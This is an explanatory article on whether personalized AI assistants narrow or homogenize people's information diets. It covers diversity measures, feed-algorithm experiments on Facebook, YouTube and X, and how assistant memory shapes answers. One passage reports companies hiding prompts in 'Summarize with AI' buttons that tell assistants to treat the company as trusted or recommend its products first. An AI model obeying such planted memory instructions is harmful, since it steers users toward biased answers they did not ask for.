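# Personalized AI Assistants and the Homogenization of Information Diets

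## Two ways an information diet can narrow

A personalized AI assistant is a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that adapts its answers using information about the user. People ask these systems for facts, advice and arguments, and the answers become part of their information diet, which is the facts, topics, sources, opinions and arguments a person encounters over a period. People worry that this diet could narrow in two ways. First, an assistant that stores information about its users may keep giving each of them the same narrow range of material. Second, because most assistants run on a few widely shared models, whole populations may come to read, write and believe the same things.

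Suppose a city is about to vote on a tram line, and four residents ask an assistant whether the tram is a good idea: a shopkeeper on the route, a commuter, the parent of a child with asthma, and a retired accountant who follows the city budget. Suppose also that four considerations are worth knowing about: the tram's effects on shops, travel times and air quality, and its cost. A personalized assistant might tell the shopkeeper about trade, the commuter about travel times, the parent about air quality and the accountant about the cost. An assistant with no information about the residents might tell all four about the cost. Either way, each resident hears about only one consideration. But when the residents meet at the town hall, those who used the personalized assistant can share all four considerations with each other, while those who used the other assistant can discuss only the cost.

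Three measures of diversity distinguish the two ways a diet can narrow. Within-user diversity is how varied one person's material is. Between-user diversity is how much the material differs from one person to the next. Pooled diversity is how varied the material is across all users. In 2011, Eli Pariser used the term "filter bubble" for a diet that an algorithm narrows by selecting what it predicts a user will like. That complaint is mainly about low within-user diversity. Homogenization is a loss of between-user diversity, and usually of pooled diversity too.

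### Putting numbers on it

The usual yardstick is entropy, a measure in bits of how evenly answers spread over distinct kinds. If kind *i* makes up a share pᵢ of the answers, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when all the answers are of one kind, and log₂ *n* when *n* kinds are equally common. This scale is awkward to read as diversity. In *Entropy and diversity*, the ecologist Lou Jost (2006) points out that a community of sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse as one of eight, yet their entropies are 4 bits and 3 bits. Converting the entropy *H* into an effective number, 2 to the power *H*, solves this by giving the number of equally common kinds that would have the same entropy. Four bits then become sixteen kinds and three bits become eight.

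For users who all count equally, the three quantities fit together exactly:

pooled entropy = average within-user entropy + mutual information between user and item

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about the item that comes from knowing who the user is. To see where the identity comes from, write p(x|u) for the share of kind *x* in user *u*'s diet, and p(x) for the average of those shares over all N users. The mutual information is

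I = (1/N) Σᵤ Σₓ p(x|u) log₂ [p(x|u) / p(x)]

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the sum splits into two parts. The part with log₂ p(x|u) is minus the average within-user entropy. In the part with log₂ p(x), averaging over users turns p(x|u) into p(x), which leaves the pooled entropy. Pooled entropy is therefore the average within-user entropy plus I, the between-user term. In effective numbers, this sum becomes a product, so the pooled number is the within-user number times the between-user number. As Jost notes, the between-group number is 1 when all the groups are identical and N when N equally weighted groups have nothing in common.

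Here are five things that could happen to the four residents if each asks about the tram many times in the months before the vote.

| What the residents hear | Within (bits) | Between (bits) | Pooled (bits) | Effective numbers: within × between = pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hears only about a topic of their own | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| All hear about all four topics equally | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
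| All hear only about the same topic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Each hears 70% about their own topic, 10% about each other topic | 1.36 | 0.64 | 2 | 2.56 × 1.56 = 4 |
| Two hear only about cost, two only about air | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 |

If the balanced assistant, which covers all four topics for everybody, adds mild personalization so that 70% of what each resident hears concerns their own topic, within-user entropy drops from 2 bits to 1.36, between-user entropy rises from 0 to 0.64, and the pooled figure stays at 2. Researchers could then correctly report no change, a gain in diversity, or a loss, depending on whether they measured only the pool, compared users with each other, or followed individuals.

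In the last row, the more troubling case, the assistant sorts residents into two rough types and tells each type about only one topic. Each person's diet is narrower than with the balanced assistant, and the city as a whole loses two of its four topics, even though residents differ more from each other. So both worries can be true at once, and evidence for one does not count against the other.

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, make much the same point about recommendation algorithms, using variances instead of entropies. They place every item on a numerical scale of genre, then measure the variance between users' average genres and the average variance within each user's own consumption. They define the filter bubble effect as the between-user variance divided by the within-user variance, and homogenization as the inverse of the spread of all users'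 consumption pooled together. Under these definitions, both effects can worsen together, though earlier work had treated them as a trade-off. This happens when people's tastes shrink to narrow bands that are fairly close to each other but overlap even less than before.

The ratio of within-user entropy to pooled entropy can make users' information diets look similar when they are not. Jost illustrates the problem with two imaginary bird communities that each have fifty equally common species and share none. The ratio of their Shannon entropies is 0.85, which looks like close resemblance. The ratio of effective numbers of species is 0.5, the lowest value possible for two equally weighted communities.

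Entropy also depends on how researchers define the kinds. If one answer calls the tram too expensive and another calls it a bargain, the entropy is zero when the kinds are topics, because both answers are about cost, but not when the kinds are claims. Many studies avoid defining kinds by using embedding similarity, a score for how alike two texts are, computed from numerical representations of their meaning. However, this score can rise because two texts share a style as well as because they make the same point.

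### What is shared in an assistant, and what is personal

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on a large set of numbers, the model's parameters, which training adjusts. A base model has been trained only to predict text, using an enormous collection of writing. Given a question about trams, it may continue with an answer, three more questions, or the rest of a forum thread. Post-training then turns the base model into one that reliably behaves like an assistant, often by using human preferences between answers.

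Everyone who uses a given model uses the same parameters. If the four residents send it the same words and nothing else, it computes the same probabilities for all of them. Their answers may still differ, because the program usually picks words partly at random, but the differences don't depend on who is asking. A resident who asks once gets one answer, and a single answer has zero entropy whatever the model. Within-user diversity is therefore meaningful only when measured over a period of use or over repeated runs of the same question.

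The text that reaches the model along with the question varies from person to person. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025), a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, describes the sources of that text. Users supply some of it in their own messages, for example by mentioning their neighborhood when they ask about restaurants. More comes from earlier turns of the conversation and from standing instructions in the account settings. Retrieval fetches documents or stored memories and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Memory is information about a user that an assistant stores from past conversations and adds to later ones. Sampson and Bogen compare it to a filing cabinet and stress that it leaves the underlying model unchanged. Developers can also train a model further on a particular group's data, though they do this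 far more often for organizations and fields of work than for individuals.

This kind of memory is now common. In *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, ITIF, a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, lists the main steps: OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to past conversations in 2025, Google connected Gemini to users' mail, photos and search in 2026, and Microsoft has announced similar features for Copilot. ITIF adds that personalization is old and that people mostly like systems that save them from repeating themselves.

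The shared parameters tend to make different people's answers more similar, and the personal text tends to make them more different. Retrieval from the web can do either, depending on whether the system fetches the same few pages for everybody.

Assistants also differ in form from the search engines and social feeds that came before them. Search engines and feeds return ranked lists of links or posts. The ranking matters a great deal, but users still see headlines from several named sources and choose among them, and even a headline they don't open shows them that another view exists. An assistant reads the material, selects from it and writes a single text. If its answer about a tram line leaves out air quality, nothing on the screen shows the omission. However, a single answer can also present four considerations to a reader who would have clicked on a link about only one.

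The Reuters Institute (2026), a center for the study of journalism at Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets about news. Its chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports how many respondents in 27 markets say they always or often follow links to the original news source. For links in search results the figure is 19%, for those on social media 17%, and for those in AI answers only 4%. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed in those markets, although The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* printed it next to a figure for active users. Only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news at all, which suggests that about four in ten of those users click through often, by their own account. People probably overstate their good habits, but the figures still do not show that those who get news from chatbots almost never look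 at the sources.

### How many people ask

Use of AI assistants for information is growing much faster than their use for news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports the Reuters Institute's latest survey on generative AI. Across six countries, 51% of respondents now use systems like ChatGPT weekly, up from 34% in 2025 and 18% in 2024. In the past week, 38% had used one to get information, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. Respondents used them to research topics (24%), ask for advice (20%) and ask factual questions (18%). Many people also see AI answers without looking for them, and 57% had seen one in a search engine that week.

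News is a small part of this. Simon puts weekly use for news at 9% in the six countries. In the larger survey, the Reuters Institute found 10%, up from 7% a year earlier. The figure was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Press Gazette noted that the growth has not reached Britain or the United States. By comparison, 54% get news from social media and video networks and 52% from television, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

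Company figures point the same way but are harder to check. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than a billion users. By November, the company's Adam Fry put the number at 1.2 billion and said ChatGPT's search-like queries were "roughly one-fifth" of Google's volume, according to Schwartz's *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* noted that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison.

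For most people, then, an assistant supplies only part of the diet, so even one that gives everyone the same answers can widen diets. Suppose that the four residents each hear only about their own topic in their usual reading, and that an assistant then replaces a tenth of that reading and gives all four the same material on a fifth topic, noise. Between-user entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.8, as expected, but average within-user entropy rises from 0 to 0.47, and pooled entropy rises from 2 to 2.27. Everyone's diet widens because the assistant added a topic that none of them was getting. If it had displaced more of their reading, pooled entropy would eventually have fallen. Whether uniform answers narrow a diet therefore depends on what they replace, and the survey evidence on this is only suggestive. Simon reports that people who use AI for information say they use search engines less and,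 by a smaller margin, news less.

### Exposure, expression and belief

Everything so far concerns exposure, meaning what reaches a person. Expression is what the person then writes or says, and belief is what the person takes to be true. One can change without the others, though people often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

Suppose the accountant already favors the tram and asks an assistant for a letter to the council. The draft leads with clean air, which the accountant has never much cared about, but it reads well, so the accountant sends it. The assistant has changed the accountant's expression without changing their belief. If forty other residents do the same, the council receives forty more letters about clean air and may conclude that the city is preoccupied with it. The residents' expression has then become part of the council's exposure. This route is common.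 OpenAI's usage data, *Signals individual data* (2026), separates "asking", where the user wants information, from "doing", where the user wants ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task. Asking is the largest category outside work, but people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as elsewhere.

Exposure and belief can also narrow independently. Four residents could read four different arguments for voting yes and all arrive at the same opinion. They could also read an identical answer and still disagree, because the commuter and the shopkeeper weigh it differently. Trust in an answer doesn't show that it changed anyone's opinion, since somebody can trust an answer about tram fares without changing their mind about trams. Simon reports that 75% of people who use AI for factual questions trust the answers, but only 21% of users give more reliable information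 as a reason for using it, compared with 64% for convenience, the leading reason.

The methods of study differ accordingly. A researcher who sends a thousand prompts to a model learns what the model produces, but not what people read. Anwar and colleagues similarly distinguish the items a system recommends from the items people consume. Comparing essays written with and without an assistant measures expression. To show an effect on belief, researchers must ask people what they think after using an assistant and compare their answers with those of similar people who did not use one.

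## What experiments on recommendation feeds found

Long before people asked chatbots about politics, critics of search engines and social media had described how personalization might narrow an information diet. Pariser did so in *The Filter Bubble*, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a related case in *#Republic*. Their hypothesis is a causal chain:

1. A person clicks on, watches or likes certain items.
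2. A recommendation system uses that record to predict what will hold the person's attention.
3. The system places those items at the top of the feed and leaves others out.
4. The person sees a narrower range of views.
5. The person's opinions become more extreme, or their dislike of the other side grows.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a possible feedback loop in which people engage with posts that match their politics, the algorithm responds by showing them more such posts, and their next clicks are even more one-sided.

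Selective exposure, people's tendency to seek material that agrees with them, could produce the same narrow diet without any algorithmic prediction. Someone who sees only conservative posts may have an algorithm that hides the rest, or may have conservative friends. Surveys that find extreme opinions alongside one-sided reading can't separate these explanations or show whether the reading caused the opinions. Experiments can do both if they change one step of the chain and keep the others the same.

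### Do algorithms narrow what people see?

Facebook feeds were politically lopsided in the summer of 2020. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, used data on every active adult user in the United States. They estimated each user's political leaning and classified pages and groups by the leanings of their audiences. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only about one user in five got more than three quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Posts about politics made up just 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news 6.7%, so much of the like-minded material was presumably things like family photographs.

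None of this shows how much the algorithm contributed, because people's friends tend to share their politics anyway. To test its effect, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, for three months during the 2020 election campaign. On Facebook, these users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The usual ranking had evidently been showing them less of this material, as the filter bubble hypothesis predicts.

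The other changes fit the hypothesis less well. The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the research team's own summary, reports that under the chronological feed, political content on Facebook rose by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, while uncivil posts fell by 43%. People also spent about a fifth less time on the platform. So the algorithm made feeds more congenial and less civil, but it also reduced political content and content from untrustworthy sources.

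On YouTube, the algorithm seems to have worked against narrowing, at least for the most partisan viewers. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of Americans and had automated accounts replay them. Four accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same record of each. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three ignored the person's choices and picked the top recommendation in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers defined the person's own contribution as a difference:

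preference = partisanship of the videos the person watched − partisanship of the videos the recommendations supplied

This number was positive under all three rules, and it was largest for people who had watched a lot of far-right content. It would have been negative if the algorithm were pulling people toward partisan material. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the history was 30 videos long or 120. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after a long history. Because the viewing data come from 2021 and 2022, and YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, they can't show whether earlier complaints about the site were justified.

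Even so, recommendations have a strong influence on what people watch. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, recruited 2,142 frequent YouTube users to install a browser extension for a month. For some users, the extension played videos from reliable and politically balanced news channels in the background, adding news they had not chosen to their viewing history. YouTube then recommended more news, and people watched more of it, from a wider range of political positions. Other users saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, which made no detectable difference to what they watched. Recommendations also had a stronger effect on later viewing than viewing had on later recommendations. Changing a user's viewing history therefore changes what they watch next, but whether their information diet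 becomes narrower or wider depends on what goes into that history and how the platform uses it.

### Do narrower feeds change opinions?

Guess and colleagues found no significant change in issue polarization, affective polarization (dislike of the opposing political side), political knowledge or other key attitudes after three months of chronological feeds. Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter bubble more directly. Their study of 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months compared an ordinary feed with one that gave a lower rank to everything from like-minded friends, pages and groups.

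The share of like-minded content was 53.7% in the ordinary feeds and 36.2% in the altered ones. Content from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and content from sources that leaned neither way rose from 25.6% to 35.9%. If these averages are treated as a single feed, the effective number of source types rises from 2.74 to 2.98, where 3 would be a perfectly even split. The change had no detectable effect on any of the eight main measures of attitude, which included affective polarization, extremity of ideology and belief in false claims about the election. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero. They also found no effects in 272 subgroup comparisons.

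Selective exposure is part of the explanation. When people in the altered condition saw a like-minded post, they were more likely to click, comment or share than people with ordinary feeds were. Nyhan and colleagues also point out that politics is a small part of Facebook, that Facebook is a small part of most people's information diets, and that people are hard to persuade during a presidential election. For ethical reasons they only reduced like-minded content, and they caution that increasing it might have a larger effect on polarization than reducing it does.

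A third experiment from the same project removed reshared posts from people's feeds. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics, this cut the political news in their feeds by more than half. Their knowledge of the news declined, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

The most serious criticism of the chronological-feed study is that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed Facebook's algorithm during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that the company made 63 "break-glass" changes, which were temporary emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% after the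 election, in a period that overlapped with the experiment.

The 68.8% rise in untrustworthy content under the chronological feed is equivalent to a 40.9% reduction under the algorithm. If the emergency measures had cut untrustworthy content under the algorithm by 24% throughout the study, an ordinary algorithm would still have reduced it by about 22%, roughly half the published gap. This calculation is rough, since the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency measures covered only part of the study period. The effect on attitudes is harder to estimate, because the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually restrained algorithm, and an ordinary one might have had effects that this one didn't.

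Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that results might differ if Facebook's usual algorithm were compared with another ranking system. That doesn't fully answer the objection that the usual algorithm itself had changed. *Science*, which published the study, ran an editorial alerting readers to the concerns, but its editor in chief, Holden Thorp, said no correction was warranted, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers. The objection is weaker for the study of like-minded sources, because both groups had algorithmic feeds and the emergency measures presumably applied to both.

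Experiments on individuals have another limit. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) notes that people in a control group still feel the indirect effects of what the treatment group sees, because the two groups interact. When an experiment changes the feeds of some thousands of people, politicians, journalists and most of the participants' friends also keep the old algorithm. These experiments would therefore miss any polarization that an algorithm causes across a country by changing what people post, rather than what any one person reads.

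In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their own video site so that they did not depend on an existing platform. The site looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations from YouTube's own network. They recruited 8,883 people across four experiments. In three of the experiments, participants watched an opening video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose further videos from lists of four. Balanced lists had two videos on each side, while slanted lists had three that agreed with the video just watched and one that disagreed.

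Slanted lists changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often with slanted lists than with balanced ones, and conservatives chose liberal videos 12 points less often. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the differences were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from the same experiment on the minimum wage, where slanted lists moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. However, the contrast between the lists was fairly mild. Slanted lists still offered videos from both sides in a three-to-one ratio, which has an entropy of 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split.

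The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", a stronger hypothesis in which recommendations grow steadily more extreme. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci had made this charge against YouTube in 2018. Liu and colleagues showed 1,032 people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage, some of constant extremity and some increasingly extreme. The increase made no detectable difference. For moderates, it did matter whether the videos were liberal or conservative. Moderates in the earlier experiments had also moved slightly toward the side of their opening video when slanted lists followed it. The experiments could therefore detect persuasion, and the side of the videos people were given had more effect than the slant of the recommendations.

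These viewing sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and the recommendations did not draw on participants' own histories. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of use, or effects on a small and susceptible minority. Yu and colleagues ran a longer experiment with people's real accounts and also found no effect on affective polarization, belief accuracy or support for democratic norms.

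### Switching the algorithm on is different from switching it off

Almost all participants in the Facebook experiments had used the algorithm before the researchers removed or altered it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also studied what happens when people start using the algorithm. They could do this because X users in 2023 could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and about a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people, and X was not involved in the study.

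| Outcome | Algorithm switched on, compared with staying chronological | Algorithm switched off, compared with staying algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

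All the figures for switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of those for switching it off are. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The figure for switching it off was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The switching-off comparison included about three times as many people, so a small sample can't explain its null result. Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people identified with.

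Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in which accounts people follow. Suppose the shopkeeper on the tram route switches from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one. The algorithm shows posts by an anti-tram campaigner the shopkeeper has never heard of, and the shopkeeper starts following the campaigner. If the shopkeeper later turns the algorithm off, the campaigner's posts keep appearing, because a chronological feed shows posts from every followed account.

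The data fit this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. The researchers also worked out what each person would see on a chronological feed at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts would be 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had kept the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the accounts people followed.

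The asymmetry may instead reflect differences between the people who started on each feed. The researchers randomized which feed people moved to, but people had chosen their starting feed. Those on the chronological feed were somewhat older and better educated, and more of them used X for news. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences. But people who deliberately turn off an algorithm may also react differently when it comes back, and a survey of age and education would not detect that.

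If the explanation through followed accounts is right, it limits what any switch-off experiment can show. Such an experiment takes people who have used an algorithm for years and compares those who keep it with those who have just lost it. This measures the effect of a few more weeks or months of ranking, but not what the algorithm had already done to both groups' friendships, subscriptions and opinions. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, though they also found no sign that the effect varied with how long people had been on Facebook. Gauthier and colleagues point to experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, which cuts them off from the accounts they follow as well as from the ranking. One of these, in 2018, reduced political polarization.

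The X results also differ from the filter bubble hypothesis because the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for everybody. Compared with the chronological feed, the share rose from 5.4% to 9.3% among Democrats and from 52.4% to 54.2% among Republicans and independents. If all the Democrats' feeds are treated as one, the entropy across the two sides rises from 0.30 to 0.45 bits, so the average Democrat's political diet became more varied. Opinions shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. This looks more like a shift shared by all users than a bubble around each one, and opinions moved without the feeds narrowing much. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* also reported a Republican skew, in the feeds that TikTok showed to automated accounts.

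### Hostile posts

Perhaps hostility does more than a shortage of opposing views to make people dislike the other party. Piccardi and colleagues tested this on X in the summer of 2024, also without the platform's help. Their browser extension used a language model to score political posts on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. They counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four of these signs. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds before the experiment.

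In the study, 1,256 people completed three days of ordinary use followed by seven days with altered feeds. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added extra hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Afterwards, participants rated their warmth toward people in the opposing party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder than theirs.

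Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to roughly three years of the long-term rise in partisan animosity in the United States, which makes them sound larger than two degrees out of a hundred. The confidence intervals nearly touch zero, running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the reduction, and the final survey came right after the experiment, so how long the changes lasted is unknown. Still, this intervention changed affective polarization within a week, while three months of fewer like-minded posts on Facebook did not. The kind of content that researchers remove from a feed seems to matter more than how closely its sources match the reader's politics.

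### From feeds to assistants

When language models select what appears in a feed, they may narrow it more than older algorithms did. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, gave three language models the recent viewing histories of real YouTube users, concentrating on right-leaning histories, and asked them to reorder YouTube's recommendations to suit each user. In YouTube's own order, a video that shared the history's political lean was no more likely than chance to rank above one that didn't. With the language models, the probability rose to between 59% and 71%, and the range of political positions in the top ten shrank. Asking the models for variety as well as relevance brought the range back to about YouTube's level. The researchers measured only rankings, not opinions, but their results suggest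 that a system that matches recommendations to a person's history can produce the narrowing Pariser feared, even where an engagement algorithm had not.

But assistants mostly compose answers instead of ranking items, so some of the reasons feeds had such weak effects may no longer apply. Facebook users could scroll past posts they disliked and seek out those they agreed with, which is harder to do within a single text. Politics was also a small part of the feed, whereas a resident who asks about the tram gets an answer entirely about the tram. The opening videos in the experiments by Liu and colleagues may be a closer analogy than the lists of recommendations, since participants had to watch at least some of a video that somebody else had picked, and these videos did shift moderates a little. If so, one composed answer could have more influence than one slanted list, whether it broadens the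 reader's view or narrows it. Some researchers argue that chatbots moderate opinion. Users still choose the question, however, so selective exposure can still occur through how they word it.

The findings on hostile posts probably apply less to assistants. Feed algorithms favor posts that get a reaction. On X, posts in the algorithmic feed had several times as many likes and comments as those in the chronological feed. An assistant has no stock of angry posts to rank, and it would normally have to write or quote something hostile before the user saw it. Its developers may still train it on users' approval, but that rewards pleasing answers more than provocative ones. The common political tilt that Gauthier and colleagues found on X is more likely to have a parallel in assistants, because a political lean in a model's shared parameters would reach all of its users, whatever their party.

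An assistant's memory is its closest equivalent to a list of followed accounts, since both let one session shape later ones. But following an account is a deliberate choice, while an assistant may draw on old conversations that the user has forgotten. YouTube's sidebar stopped reflecting a far-right history after about 30 videos, whereas a stored note that someone opposes the tram may never fade. If the user deletes the note, the assistant will answer as it would have without it, but this does not undo the opinions the user has formed in the meantime or the habit of asking about some things and not others. An experiment that turned memory off for long-standing users would therefore have the same weakness as the Facebook studies. A better test would be to turn memory on for randomly chosen people who have never used it.

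## How stored memory changes the range of an assistant's answers

Nobody seems to have published that experiment yet. Researchers have run a simpler one in which they ask models the same question many times, with and without stored memory, and compare how varied the answers are.

In these systems, a remark from one conversation passes through three steps before it affects an answer in another. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MemBubble*, write the steps as follows, where H is the user's history of conversations and q is a new question:

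M = W(H)

r = R(M, q)

y ~ π(y | q, r)

W is the writing step, which turns the history into a stored memory M. R is the retrieval step, which picks the stored items r that look relevant to the question. In the last line, the model draws its answer y from a probability distribution π that depends on the question and the retrieved items.

Suppose the shopkeeper once asked an assistant to word a sign about roadworks outside the shop, and the writing step stored "User owns a shop on the tram route". Months later, the shopkeeper asks what to consider before the vote. The retrieval step fetches the note, and answers about trade become more likely. If the shopkeeper had also mentioned cycling to work but the writing step had left that out, the later steps could not recover it.

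### What assistants store

ChatGPT's original memory, launched in 2024, was a list of short notes about the user. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 2,050 of these notes in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. Their data came from 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested it from OpenAI and donated it. Only 65 of the 80 had any notes.

Only 4% of the notes followed a message with words such as "remember" or "store", and ChatGPT added the other 96% without a detectable request. A search for such words will miss some requests, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that users asked for very few of the notes. About half of the notes (52%) contained psychological information, and 73% of those, or nearly two in five of all the notes, recorded a desire, a category that covers preferences, wishes and goals. More than a quarter (28%) contained personal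 data as European law defines it, and 7% contained especially sensitive kinds, most often about health. OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive information unless the user asks.

An AI judge rated 77% of the notes as statements or paraphrases of the user's words, 14% as logical inferences, and the rest as weakly supported or unsupported. When ChatGPT writes a note, it can record a single request as a lasting preference. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", though the user may have been choosing music for someone else's party.

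Companies have also tried to insert instructions into the memories that assistants keep about their users. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security researchers found more than fifty prompts from 31 companies embedded in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts told assistants to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. If the same instruction were stored for many users, the answers they receive would become more alike, whereas personalization normally makes answers differ more.

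ChatGPT now relies less on separate notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a system, introduced in June 2026, in which a background process draws on many conversations and keeps revising what ChatGPT remembers about the user. After a trip to Singapore, for example, the process updates the memory to say that the visit has happened rather than that it is planned. OpenAI tests whether the system recalls facts, follows preferences and stays current. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the score for following preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. None of the three tests measures how varied the answers are, and a system that gets better at following preferences could easily give less varied answers.

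An example from OpenAI shows why it is hard to judge whether memory narrows an assistant's answers. When a user wants help with a few free days in Singapore, ChatGPT without memory suggests the waterfront, Chinatown, Little India, the food markets, and either a botanic garden or a beach. When ChatGPT has notes about wildlife photography, quiet dinners and air conditioning, it plans the trip around gardens, a bird park and a night safari, and advises against the beach and a packed tour of the usual city sights. The second plan suits this user better and includes places the first left out, but it also gives the user a narrower picture of Singapore.

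### Memory in today's products

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. It searches the user's history only when context is likely to help. It can also use memory to word a web search, for example by adding the user's location or diet to a search for restaurants. Memory then influences which pages the model reads as well as how it interprets them. A list below the answer shows where personal details came from, although OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor.

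Claude's memory reached all users in March 2026, according to Syracuse University. Anthropic now turns it on by default for individual users. Claude saves sensitive topics only if the user allows it, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, and it doesn't store immigration status or criminal history at all. Google's optional Personal Intelligence feature links Gemini to the user's mail, photos and searches. It also draws on YouTube, according to Woodward's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026). Google advertises book recommendations based on the user's reading history and travel tips based on past choices.

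Some assistants also send briefings that the user didn't request that day. In an ordinary conversation, the user chooses what to ask about, but in a briefing the system chooses the topic as well as the content, partly from stored memory. This removes a safeguard, because a user who has to think of a question can at least ask about something new.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* describes Pulse, a service that prepared research summaries overnight. Pulse chose topics from memory, the user's ratings, connected apps and the news, and it included neighboring topics to "balance personalization with discovery". OpenAI retired it in June 2026 and pointed users to scheduled tasks, which can produce a similar daily digest. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) then introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. Since late October, dots have been able to text updates to some American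 subscribers.

Google's equivalent, the Daily Brief, is a morning list of priorities drawn from the user's mail, calendar and past chats, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*. Most of it concerns deadlines and errands, so it probably has little effect on what people learn about public affairs, though the same design could deliver news.

### Ten answers to one question

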